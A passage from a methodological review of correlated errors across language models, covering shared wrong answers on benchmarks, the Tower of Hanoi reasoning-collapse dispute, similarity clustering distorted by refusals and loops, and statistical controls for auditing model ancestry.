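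*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler measure, which is how often two models chose the same wrong option on the questions they both got wrong. The data came from the Hugging Face leaderboard and from HELM, a leaderboard at Stanford.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong option | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
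| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

The expected figure is lower for Hugging Face because most of its questions have ten options, while HELM's have four. Every pair of models on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on HELM exceeded the expected figure.

Unreadable answers can't explain the Hugging Face result, because the researchers took the option each model ranked highest as its answer to every question. Another kind of degenerate failure could still affect such data, since two weak models that always choose option A will agree on every question they both get wrong. But if habits like this caused most of the agreement, we would expect it to be strongest among the weakest models, and both studies found the reverse. According to Kim and colleagues' regression for HELM, two models from different companies would agree on about 74% of their shared errors if each were one standard deviation above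 average in accuracy, and on about 52% if each were one standard deviation below.

On HELM, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 agreed far more than their accuracy could explain. Both models got the same roughly 3,100 questions wrong, about 22% of the total, and they chose the same wrong option on all but about four of them (99.87% agreement). Two Llama models with a documented relationship agreed on 97% of their shared errors. Kim and colleagues know of no public statement that text-unicorn and Palmyra X v3 are related. So many identical errors are very strong evidence of some connection, which might be shared weights or a mix-up in the leaderboard's records.

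Shared errors matter because developers increasingly use one model to grade another. A grader that makes the same mistake as the model it is grading will mark the mistake as correct. Goel and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B judge free-text answers without seeing the solutions. It marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B got 41% right and Llama-3.1-70B got 51%.

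### Failing together and giving the same answer

Two models can share errors in two ways. They can be wrong on the same questions, and they can give the same wrong answers to those questions. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou separate the two. Their main analysis covers 38 models, each of which answered questions from ten families of benchmarks five times. They tracked unreadable outputs separately and calculated agreement from the readable answers only. For each pair of models:

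shared wrong answers = J × E

J is the number of cases both models get wrong divided by the number at least one model gets wrong. E is the share of the cases both get wrong in which their answers match.

In the hypothetical test, the 60 readable questions give J = 15/45 and E = 5/15, so J × E is 0.11. If a grader counted the 40 shared breakdowns as identical wrong answers, they would inflate J to 55/85 and E to 45/55, and J × E would rise to 0.53.

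J also rises when some questions are much harder than others, because almost any two models will both fail the hard ones. E is therefore closer to a measure of specific errors, though it can also be high for uninteresting reasons.

Tieman and Markou wanted to know whether models that write in structurally similar ways also share more wrong answers. They collected 50 responses from each model to each of 100 open-ended prompts, and measured how well the responses of two models compress together:

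distance = (C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y)))/max(C(x), C(y))

C(x) is the compressed size of response x, and C(xy) is the compressed size of responses x and y joined together. If two responses compress to 1,000 bytes each and to 1,600 bytes together, their distance is 0.6. If they were identical, the second would add almost nothing to the compressed size, and the distance would be close to 0.

Two responses can also compress well together just because they have similar lengths or use the same characters. To remove this effect, the researchers shuffled the bytes of every response, which destroys only their order, and measured the distances again. Their diversity score is the part of the real distance that the shuffled distance doesn't predict.

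Pairs of models with higher diversity scores shared fewer wrong answers. The correlation averaged −0.216 across the ten benchmark families (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122) after the researchers controlled for the models' accuracy and for how similar their responses were in meaning. It was negative in all ten families. It was also negative for each part separately, at −0.200 for J and −0.141 for E, so structurally similar models were more likely to fail together and more likely to give the same wrong answer when they did.

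The correlation of −0.216 is modest. It corresponds to about 5% of the variation in ranks, and it shrank to −0.128 and −0.106 when the researchers measured similarity of meaning with two better programs. But the diversity score comes from chat responses and the errors come from unrelated exam questions, so a breakdown on particular questions could not have produced the correlation. Some lasting feature of how the models generate text seems to be connected with their mistakes.

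### Why do unrelated models choose the same wrong answer?

Attractive wrong options probably explain much of the agreement. Kim and colleagues calculated their expected figures by assuming that a model that is wrong picks at random among the wrong options, but exam writers design those options to be tempting. Suppose that on every four-option question, one wrong option attracts 75% of all wrong answers. Two independent models would then give the same wrong answer on about 60% of the questions they both miss, which is the average on HELM.

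*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested fifteen models on legal questions. Among the models that got a question wrong, an average of 87% chose the same wrong option. This did not mean that the answer was beyond current models, because for 98.4% of the questions at least one model was right, although some of those answers may have been lucky guesses. A majority vote was correct on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

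Tieman and Markou account for attractive options by estimating how often two models should give the same wrong answer to a question, based on how often the other 36 models do. They found that wrong answers from different models coincided up to 3.2 times as often as they would if the models chose at random. CAPA assumes that models choose randomly among the wrong options, so some of the agreement it reports comes from the questions rather than the pair of models.

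Faulty answer keys can make capable models appear to share errors when their answers are right. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 37 models on more than 12,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. All 37 were marked wrong on 160 questions. On seven questions, at least 36 of the models gave the same answer and were marked wrong, but for six of the seven, the official answer was mistaken or more than one option was correct. Such agreement was rare, and most of the official answers were correct.

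A few mistakes in a test's answer key can matter a great deal when models are accurate, because they account for a large share of the answers marked wrong. Suppose, hypothetically, that a test has 1,000 questions with ten options each, and that 1% of the official answers are wrong. Two independent models that each answer half the questions correctly would give the same answer on about 12% of the questions where both are marked wrong. If each model answered 90% correctly, that figure would rise to about 47%, mainly because both would give the true answer where the key is wrong. Mistakes in answer keys could therefore explain some of the tendency for better models to share more errors, though how much depends on how many official answers are wrong.

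Common ancestry explains part of the agreement, but apparently not most of it. On Hugging Face, two models with different developers and architectures had a predicted agreement of about 40%, far above the 13% expected from random choice. Sharing a developer added 7 percentage points, and sharing an architecture added 8. Many of the 349 models were fine-tuned versions of other developers' models, so the architecture effect probably includes some effect of shared weights.

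Common training data is harder to assess, because comparing only models from different developers doesn't rule it out. Tieman and Markou offer only an intuition that models are converging because of similar data, architectures and training methods, and possibly distillation. Testing the role of data would require training models on deliberately different data and comparing their errors.

Goel and colleagues found that models agreed only slightly more on harder questions, so difficulty alone is unlikely to explain why better models share more errors.

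### When every model scores zero

Shared errors are least informative when every model fails completely. A dispute began with *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), an Apple paper that tested reasoning models on four kinds of puzzle. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, which has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 255 for eight disks and 1,023 for ten.

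Shojaee and colleagues tested OpenAI's o3-mini at two settings, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and a smaller model distilled from R1. All of them did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to nearly zero as the puzzles grew, though not all at the same size. Near that point, they began to write less reasoning, even though they were well below their output limits. The researchers concluded that current reasoning models may face fundamental barriers to general reasoning. *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, a commentary in Communications of the ACM, went further and called the chance of such models reaching human-level general intelligence "truly remote". It also conceded that many people fail the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks.

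The shared collapse is almost no evidence that the models are related. R1 and its distilled version have a common origin, but Claude and o3-mini also collapsed, and they have no known connection with those two or with each other. What the collapse shows about ability depends on why each model scored zero.

### Output limits and impossible puzzles

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, argued that the experiments had confused several kinds of failure. One objection was that some solutions were too long for the models to write out. Each move takes about 10 tokens, so a 13-disk solution needs about 82,000, more than the 64,000 available to Claude and R1. However, most of the models had collapsed before nine disks, and a full nine-disk solution needs only about 5,000 tokens. Lawsen explained this by arguing that models sometimes stop early by choice. In one replication,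 a model broke off its list of moves, writing that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, and nearly all the answers were correct. Lawsen ran only a small number of trials. The program is a standard textbook exercise, so a model that can write it may still be unable to carry out all 32,767 moves.

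Another objection concerned the River Crossing puzzle, in which pairs of actors and agents share a boat and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is present. If the boat holds three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs. The original experiments included such cases and scored every response to them as a failure. A model that correctly recognised the puzzle as impossible would have scored zero, just like a model that wrote nonsense.

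In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues removed the impossible puzzles and the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks, and replied that the main finding still held. With eight disks, the first illegal move typically came around move 40 of 255, long before any length limit, and a model that only stopped early would not have made an illegal move. In River Crossing, most models failed with just three pairs, a puzzle that takes only 11 moves. Giving the models the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi didn't help. The researchers had also kept only responses in the requested format, so unreadable answers should not explain the zero scores.

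One of their additional tests suggests that sampling settings still mattered. With the temperature at zero, R1 collapsed on the Tower of Hanoi at 8 disks, but with ordinary sampling it solved 18.2% of those puzzles. In another puzzle, about rearranging stacks of blocks, it collapsed at 4 blocks with zero temperature and at 30 with sampling. Looping is one possible cause, since it is more common at low temperatures. However, the format check should have removed any response that looped without giving a solution.

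Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated both puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. To test the objection about length, they asked for only a few moves at a time. The model still failed consistently once there were about eight disks, so long output was not the main problem. When two copies of the model took turns, they did worse, making mostly legal moves but going back and forth without reaching the goal.

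River Crossing turned out very differently. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable puzzles, Gemini reliably solved cases with as many as 100 pairs and a boat that holds four. It did worst with four or five pairs and a boat that holds three. It had little trouble with three pairs and a boat that holds two, the size at which most of Apple's models had already collapsed. The shared collapse on River Crossing therefore came partly from impossible puzzles and partly from the limits of particular models.

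### Small errors over many moves

The early illegal moves in the Tower of Hanoi are good evidence against a length limit, but they don't show that the models can't reason about the puzzle. A small, constant chance of error at each move would also produce them. If a model makes its first mistake by move 40 half the time, it gets about 98.3% of moves right, and its chance of completing 255 moves without a mistake is about 1%.

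*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested this explanation by asking models for the first part of a ten-disk solution and varying the number of moves requested. The disks had random labels, so a memorised solution would not help. Accuracy collapsed as the number of moves grew, and the decline fitted a model in which small random errors accumulate. However, a constant error rate doesn't predict Shojaee and colleagues' finding that Claude made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but fewer than 50 with twelve.

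If errors do accumulate in this way, two models can both score zero even when their abilities differ greatly. The next table gives a hypothetical example in which model A gets 99% of moves right, model B gets 97%, and one wrong move makes the whole solution wrong.

| Disks | Moves | Model A succeeds | Model B succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 39% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 2% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 0.04% |
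| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | practically never |

Model B makes three times as many mistakes per move, and the difference is obvious with five or seven disks. With ten disks, both models would almost certainly fail every attempt. Shojaee and colleagues ran 25 attempts per puzzle, and zero successes in 25 attempts is compatible with a true success rate as high as 11%.

Models that fail the same puzzle can also make different kinds of mistakes. *LEAD* (2026) asks models to write down both each move and the position that results from it. This separates a model that chooses the wrong move from one that chooses correctly but loses track of where the disks are. A grader who checks only whether the puzzle was solved would give both models zero.

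*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system built from language models that got far beyond the point of collapse. It completed the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes more than a million moves, by splitting the task into small steps and correcting errors along the way. This shows that the collapse was not caused by an inability to work out the next move, though it doesn't show that a single model could complete the puzzle unaided.

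Better models seem to handle longer problems before their accuracy collapses. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, both since superseded, on nine kinds of puzzle and still found sharp collapses on longer problems.

### Different failures with the same score

Suppose that five models attempt the Tower of Hanoi with ten disks, and all five score zero. The first gives a stock refusal. The second writes correct moves until it reaches its length limit. The third solves the puzzle but numbers the pegs 1 to 3, while the grading program expects 0 to 2. The fourth places a large disk on a small one at move 40. The fifth gets stuck in a loop before making its first move.

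*Circular Reasoning* describes a real example similar to the fifth case. A reasoning model given a variation on the Tower of Hanoi became unsure what the question meant. It then kept repeating one sentence about how many times each disk should move, and never proposed a move. A grader who saw only that the solution was missing might conclude that the model can't solve the puzzle, when it had not settled what the question meant.

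Only the fourth of the five models made a mistake in the puzzle itself. The third solved it, the second might have solved it with more room, and there is no evidence either way for the first and fifth. Kappa can't distinguish these cases because it is undefined when both models in a pair score zero. A chart of their scores would show the same collapse for all five, making them look equally incapable.

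## When do groups of similar models merely reflect breakdowns?

Because a test score discards nearly everything a model wrote, some researchers compare the responses themselves and group the models by similarity. These groups often match developers' product lines. But a model that refuses or loops on many prompts produces a lot of nearly identical text, which can determine the group it falls into.

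### From responses to a tree of models

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) groups models by a common procedure. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, here a list of 384 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The paper averages each model's vectors and calculates the cosine distance (1 minus cosine similarity) between each pair of averages. It then builds a tree by average linkage, which repeatedly joins the two closest models or groups until all are connected. The distance between two groups is the average distance between their members.

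In a hypothetical example, an embedding model represents refusals along one direction and two kinds of content along two others, with all three directions perpendicular. Models A and B are unrelated, and each refuses 60% of its prompts. A answers the rest with the first kind of content, and B answers the rest with the second. A's sibling, fine-tuned from the same base model, never refuses and always writes the first kind.

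| Model | Refusals | First kind of content | Second kind of content |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| B | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
| A's sibling | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The cosine similarities are:

A with B = 0.6²/(0.6² + 0.4²) = 0.69

A with its sibling = 0.4/√(0.6² + 0.4²) = 0.55

Clustering therefore groups A with B, although they share only refusals. Without the refusals, A's similarity to B falls to 0 and its similarity to its sibling rises to 1.

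In this example, clustering joins the wrong pair whenever A and B refuse more than about 56% of prompts. A lower rate might be enough in practice. Identically worded refusals all have the same vector, so averaging them preserves its length, while the vectors for answers to different questions point in different directions and partly cancel out. If this cancellation halved the length of the content part, a refusal rate of 39% would be enough.

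Comparing responses prompt by prompt helps only if the models break down on different prompts. *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models* (Qiao, Ding and Fan, 2026) measures the distance between two models' responses to the same prompt, then averages over all prompts. In the example, that distance is 0 for two matching responses and √2 for two perpendicular ones. If A and B refuse the same prompts, their average distance is 0.57, compared with 0.85 between A and its sibling, so clustering still wrongly pairs A with B. If they refuse independently, their refusals coincide on only 36% of prompts, which raises their average distance to 0.91, and clustering pairs A with its sibling.

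### Two outliers among 32 models

Qiao and colleagues applied their method to 32 models from six families, using 10,000 prompts. Models in this data do resemble others in their family, since 21 of them had a nearest neighbour from the same family, compared with about five expected by chance.

GPT-2, released in 2019, and Alibaba's qwen-2.5-72b-instruct were far from all the other models. The same two were outliers with three other embedding models, so a quirk of one embedding model is an unlikely explanation. Breakdowns could still explain the result, because broken responses would probably have unusual embeddings whichever embedding model was used, and Qiao and colleagues describe no step that removes refusals, loops or empty answers. GPT-2 might well ramble because it was not trained to follow instructions, but the Qwen model was, which makes its position more surprising. A count of each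 model's invalid outputs would help to show whether breakdowns explain the distances.

The same count would help to explain why newer models were closer, on average, to models from other families (a correlation of −0.52 between release date and distance). The models may be converging on similar answers. But if older models broke down more often, their broken responses would have kept them far from other models, and better reliability alone could produce some of the trend.

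### When relatives break down at different rates

In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave nine models seven psychological questionnaires in Chinese and English. They asked each question up to five times until a response matched one of the permitted options, and recorded a non-answer if none did. This category mixes refusals, empty outputs and unreadable text with reasonable objections that a question doesn't apply to an AI.

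| Model | Developer | Non-answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | Google | 1.9% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | Google | 16.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | OpenAI | 4.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 10.9% |
| Kimi-K2 | Moonshot AI | 20.3% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | ByteDance | 21.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | 37.8% |

The two remaining models, both versions of Claude, had rates near 3%. Grouping by these rates alone would put Kimi with Doubao, which comes from another company, and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite with the Claude models rather than with the other Gemini model. The groups would also depend on the language, since Kimi failed to answer 34% of items in English but only 6% in Chinese.

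Non-answers were nevertheless a stable trait of each model. A classifier identified the right model 67% to 78% of the time from the pattern of unanswered items alone, against 11% for guessing. Its accuracy was 81% to 83% from the answers alone and about 84% from both together. So a model's failures can identify the model without showing which models it is related to. Non-answers also don't explain all the differences between related models here, because the two Gemini models differed clearly on the items they did answer.

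The retries hide many breakdowns. A model that fails half the time, independently on each attempt, would fail all five attempts only 3% of the time. A study that accepts the first response could therefore find much higher breakdown rates and group the models differently.

Fine-tuning can change refusal rates sharply even when models share a base. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), a Llama model with 70 billion parameters refused 633 times on a set of medical questions. A version fine-tuned to sound warm refused 50 times, and one fine-tuned to sound cold refused 710 times. Fine-tuning Mistral-small to sound warm instead raised its refusals on the same questions from 60 to 91.

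### Coherent answers that resemble each other

Models can also form a tight group because they give similar answers while working normally. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. The average similarity between two models' responses to the same request ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two Qwen models wrote exactly the same motto for a social media page about success and wealth.

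These are fluent, relevant answers, so general degradation doesn't explain them. The study can distinguish repetition within one model from resemblance between models, but it can't identify what causes the resemblance. Jiang and colleagues mention shared data and contamination with synthetic text as possible causes, but leave open whether pretraining, later training or something else is responsible.

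Some of the resemblance comes from answering the same request. Jiang and colleagues give a baseline similarity of 0.1 to 0.2 for random pairs of responses, but most of those pairs answer different requests. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of responses that gave different ideas in answer to the same request, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. In Jiang and colleagues' data, 61% of pairs exceeded 0.8, so a real effect remains, but that figure comes from repeated responses by single models. The lowest average similarities between different models are about the same as the similarity between different ideas.

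Counting how often each idea appears gives better evidence of convergence than the similarity scores. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label the metaphors for time in responses from 43 of the original models, and 90% of the responses compared time to a river. Jiang and colleagues had also described a smaller cluster about weaving, but only 3% of these responses used that idea. The river is a very old human metaphor, and neither study includes a reliable human comparison, so the models may simply be reproducing a human habit.

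Kayser-Bril (2025), in *Are all LLMs the same?*, compared models by the events they chose for lists of 200 dates in world history. Two lists from ChatGPT shared an average of 18 events out of 100, while a list from ChatGPT and one from Gemini shared 14. By this measure, two different models were nearly as similar as one model was to itself. All but one of the roughly 300 lists had the wrong length, ranging from 49 to 850 events. This common failure did not count as a resemblance because the comparison matched dates, not lengths.

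### Words that models choose

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) counts exact matches between answers instead of using embeddings. Parikh asked 105 models for one-word answers to 96 prompts, with eight attempts at each. "Oak" made up 95% of the answers to "Name a tree". When asked to pick any word, the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time.

The census can rule out several explanations:

- Breakdowns cannot account for the agreement, because 99.5% of the attempts produced a valid answer and Parikh discarded the rest.
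- The one-word instruction isn't responsible for the strongest preferences. Without it, "oak" still led 95% of the answers about trees.
- Models don't just choose the most common word. The favourite answer was the most frequent word among the models' answers in only 14 of 96 categories.
- Human habits explain only part of the agreement. The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of 20 categories, although the human data came from American students around 2004 who were listing several examples.

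Parikh also tested open models at successive stages of training. For OLMo 3.1 32B, the share of answers that matched the other models' favourite rose from 23% after pretraining to 54% after fine-tuning on example responses, then hardly changed in later stages. Part of this rise came from the model learning to answer questions at all. The pretrained model already preferred the favourite to other popular answers in 68% of categories, and fine-tuning didn't raise that share. However, "serendipity" never appeared in 199 attempts before fine-tuning, and afterwards it was the most common answer, at 14%.

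This evidence suggests that much of the convergence appears during fine-tuning, at least in open models. It doesn't show why different companies' fine-tuning would favour the same words. The companies might use similar examples, or text from one another's models. For commercial models, whose intermediate stages are unavailable, Parikh can argue only by analogy, and the census can't separate the effects of size, release date and later training.

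If two models both answer "oak", that is almost no evidence that they are related, and even their second choices are often the same. When models named a condiment other than "ketchup", 91% of their answers were "mustard". Rarer answers did contain some information about family. Based on these answers, the nearest neighbour was a relative for 56 of 93 models, compared with about 43 expected from how often, and how far, each model departs from the most common answers. But after adjusting for the same two factors, none of the 5,460 individual pairs stood out.

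### Recognising a model by its style

Models that choose the same ideas can still write in recognisably different ways. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on 10,000 responses from each of five chat models: ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek. It identified which model wrote new responses with 97.1% accuracy. They then trained new classifiers on altered versions of the responses, including paraphrases, translations and summaries written by another language model.

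| Text given to the classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original responses | 97.1% |
| Translated into Chinese | 91.8% |
| Paraphrased | 91.4% |
| Words in random order | 88.9% |
| Formatting only | 73.1% |
| Summarised in one paragraph | 58.1% |
| Guessing | 20% |

Word choice and formatting are distinctive, but the classifier was still over 90% accurate after translation, so much of the difference lies in the content of the responses. A few stock refusals couldn't produce these results, because a classifier has to recognise nearly every response to reach 97.1% accuracy. In a separate test of four pretrained models, Sun and colleagues used a setting that discourages repetition, and the classifier still identified the right model 87.3% of the time.

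A recognisable style is poor evidence of shared weights, because it can come from the training text. When Sun and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama and a Gemma model on the same ChatGPT dialogues, a classifier's accuracy at telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8% (chance is 50%). When they fine-tuned the same Qwen base model separately on Llama's and Gemma's responses, a classifier could tell the two resulting models apart 98.9% of the time. Clustering by style could therefore group unrelated models trained on the same model's responses and separate models that share a base.

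Like *TokenPrint*'s rankings, a classifier always picks some candidate, which can exaggerate a relationship. Sun and colleagues trained one on responses from four of the chat models and Microsoft's Phi-4, leaving out Grok, then gave it Grok's responses. It attributed 82.8% of them to ChatGPT. Grok may have been trained on ChatGPT's outputs, or ChatGPT may just have been the closest of the five models.

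### What to do with the breakdowns

Removing degenerate failures before clustering is the simplest option, and it works perfectly in the example with A and B, but the failures are hard to find. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* detects refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot" and "as an AI". This search would also remove the sentence "I cannot recommend this soup enough", and it would miss a refusal worded unusually. The study kept refusals in its disinformation test, where declining was the correct response.

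Removing broken outputs discards useful evidence, because the text a model repeats in a loop can differ sharply between model families. It also leaves only the prompts that a model answered, which can bias the comparison.

A researcher can instead remove the failures from the text and record their rate as a separate feature. This keeps the information that A refuses 60% of prompts without letting the wording of its refusals dominate the average. However, the researcher has to decide how much weight to give the rate. In the example, A and B are √2, or about 1.41, apart in content, and A and its sibling differ by 0.6 in refusal rate. If the researcher multiplies the rates by more than about 2.4 before clustering, A joins B again. A single rate also combines refusals, loops and empty answers, so separate rates are better if there is enough data.

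Clustering the models both with and without the failures, and reporting which ones change groups, is usually most informative. In the example, A moves from B to its sibling, which shows that its resemblance to B depended on refusals. Shao and colleagues report groupings based on answers, on non-answers and on both. But this produces more than one map, and a researcher who hasn't chosen the main analysis in advance may be tempted to emphasise the more striking one. Two groupings can also agree and both be wrong. In a pilot for the census, Baidu's ernie-4.5 looked like the clearest outlier because its answers were long and heavily formatted. Removing breakdowns would not have corrected this, but when limited to one word, the model gave more conventional answers than most.

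Models known to be related can help to decide which grouping to trust. *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (2026) found that quantised copies of one model were an average of 0.20 apart, compared with 0.51 for different models. The comparison included only runs with usable outputs, so it doesn't show whether the method would still group a badly damaged copy with its original.

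## Which controls separate shared structure from general damage?

Two models that break down on the same prompts can look related even if the answers they give when working normally are no more alike than those of unrelated models. The following audit uses invented numbers to show how large this effect can be.

An investigator gives 1,000 multiple-choice questions, each with four options, to a suspect model, the model it may descend from, and a healthy, unrelated model. The suspect breaks down on 300 questions, either looping or returning nothing. The candidate parent breaks down on 280 of those 300, and the unrelated model on 20. All three models answer the other 700 questions, and each pair gives the same answer on 266 of them (38%). The grading program gives every breakdown the same label, so it counts two breakdowns on the same question as agreement.

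The suspect agrees with the candidate on 54.6% of questions and with the unrelated model on 28.6%. The whole gap comes from 260 extra questions on which the suspect and the candidate both broke down, so it is not good evidence of descent. Where the models answered, the candidate resembles the suspect no more than the unrelated model does.

The investigator then quantises the unrelated model more and more crudely, until it breaks down on 280 questions. All 280 are among the suspect's 300, perhaps because those questions are the longest. The unrelated model now agrees with the suspect exactly as often as the candidate does.

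| Model compared with the suspect | Shared breakdowns | Matching answers | Raw agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate parent | 280 | 266 | 54.6% |
| Unrelated model, healthy | 20 | 266 | 28.6% |
| Unrelated model, degraded | 280 | 266 | 54.6% |

### Coding breakdowns before comparing answers

The investigator could have avoided the mistake by deciding which outputs were invalid before comparing any of them. The person deciding should not know which model produced which output, since someone who expects to find a common origin may read a garbled line as the answer "B". The investigator can then report, for each pair of models, how many questions both answered, only one answered, and neither answered. This rules out agreement that comes only from the label the grading program gives to invalid outputs.

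The coding needs a written rule for borderline cases. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026), a study of how fine-tuning changes models' traits, excludes repetition that overwhelms the content and streams of unrelated fragments. It keeps refusals, factual errors and unsafe answers, as well as answers cut off at the length limit if a reader can still interpret them. A language model sorts the responses that end normally into valid, uncertain and defective, and the researchers exclude the last two groups.

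Keeping refusals makes sense in a study of behaviour, where refusing may be the behaviour of interest. An audit of ancestry should code them separately, because unrelated models often share stock refusals.

### Background models with the same handicaps

The degraded model shows whether it is unusual for two models to break down on the same questions, which coding the breakdowns doesn't. If its 280 breakdowns had fallen on random questions, only about 84 would have been among the suspect's 300, and its raw agreement with the suspect would have been about 28%. The candidate's 280 would then have stood out, and the investigator would have had to explain them. An equally degraded control can therefore strengthen a case for kinship as well as weaken it.

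Degrading an unrelated model is a fair control only if the investigator sets the amount of damage by the total number of breakdowns, without looking at which questions they fall on. Otherwise the investigator could keep adjusting the damage until the questions matched. It is also safer to degrade several unrelated models in several ways, because crude quantisation, a short length limit and a high temperature may each break a model on different questions, and nobody may know which of these happened to the suspect model.

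Background models should also match the candidate in capability, because good models share correct answers. Two independent models that each answer 56% of four-option questions correctly will agree about 38% of the time, which is the rate in the audit. If one answered 90% correctly, they would agree about 52% of the time. An accurate candidate would therefore seem closer to the suspect than weaker background models do, even if none of these models were related to the suspect.

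Tieman and Markou controlled for accuracy when they tested whether groups of five structurally diverse models make fewer shared mistakes. Because a group chosen for diversity might do better just by containing better models, they compared each one with random groups that had a similar average and spread of accuracy. The diverse groups still gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote, so accuracy alone doesn't explain the result.

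### Known relatives as positive controls

In the audit, the suspect and the candidate agree on 38% of the questions they both answered, no more than unrelated models do. This is evidence against descent only if descendants would have agreed more often. To find out, the investigator needs to test models known to descend from the candidate, including some as badly damaged as the suspect.

Suppose that an ordinary fine-tuned version of the candidate agrees with it on 80% of valid answers, and a copy quantised until it breaks down on 300 questions still agrees on 62%. The suspect's 38% would then be strong evidence against descent by a similar route, since chance would rarely move a result from 700 questions by more than about 4 percentage points. If the damaged copy had agreed on only 39%, the audit could not have detected a damaged descendant, and the suspect's 38% would be almost no evidence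 either way. The investigator would then need more distinctive questions, such as those that Stemma selects.

### Shuffling within groups

The shuffle that calibrates CKA also works on answers. If the investigator in the audit randomly reassigns the candidate's outputs among the 1,000 questions, then on average both models will still break down on 84 questions and both will give valid answers on 504. If each model uses the four options equally often, their valid answers will match on a quarter of those 504, or 126. The shuffled agreement is therefore 84 + 126 out of 1,000, or 21%, far below the observed 54.6%.

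As with CKA, this shows only that the two sets of outputs are related. To test whether the shared breakdowns explain the agreement, the investigator should divide the questions into those that broke both models, those that broke one and those that broke neither, and shuffle outputs only within each group. All 280 shared breakdowns still coincide, and the 700 valid answers produce about 175 matches, so the baseline rises to 45.5%.

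The observed figure is still 9.1 points higher because the models agree on 38% of their valid answers instead of 25%. Shuffling can't explain this difference, but the comparison with the background models can, since unrelated models of the same ability agree just as often.

The same method works for the two models from the CKA example, which shared nothing except the 5,000 prompts that made them loop. Gröger and colleagues' calibration assumes exchangeability, which means that if the null hypothesis is true, every pairing of one model's representations with the other's is equally probable. This assumption fails when the null hypothesis is that the models share only their breakdowns, because a prompt that breaks one model then always breaks the other. It still holds within the group of prompts that break the models and within the group that don't. When the investigator shuffles only within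 these groups, the shared direction still lines up, so the baseline rises to about 0.9 and the calibrated score falls from 0.9 to about 0.

The groups have to be fine enough to capture what the breakdowns have in common. If both models broke down more severely on longer prompts, two groups would leave some of that pattern in the score, and the investigator would have to divide the broken prompts by length as well. But each division leaves fewer prompts to shuffle in each group, and a group with only one prompt can't be shuffled.

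### When the fault itself is inherited

The main objection to these controls is that a model can inherit a breakdown. If a developer copies a defective model, the copy may have the same defect. An investigator who discards every breakdown could discard the best evidence of copying.

Suppose 31 of the 280 shared breakdowns come from questions containing the word "teaspoon". Both models answer other cooking questions but loop whenever this word appears, while the degraded background models have no particular trouble with it. The loops look like any others, but their cause is specific. The investigator could write fifty new questions with the word and fifty matching ones with "tablespoon". If both models broke down on nearly all of the first set and almost none of the second, and no background model showed this pattern, the likelihood ratio would be large. The fault might still come from a published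 tokenizer that both models use, so the background models should include some that use it too.

Discarding breakdowns can also create false evidence of a relationship, because the remaining questions are not a random sample. Suppose that half of 1,000 questions are easy and half are hard, and that unrelated models agree on 60% of the easy ones and 16% of the hard ones, or 38% overall. A damaged but unrelated model breaks down on 400 of the hard questions. It agrees with the suspect model on about 53% of the 600 questions it answers, because 500 of them are easy. If an investigator compared this with the 38% for a healthy model on all 1,000 questions, the damaged model would look related.

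To prevent this, the investigator can compare every pair of models on the same questions, using only those that all the models answered. The audit's 700 questions meet this condition. But the result may then apply only to easy questions, and rare mistakes, which are the best evidence of kinship, are probably more common on hard ones.

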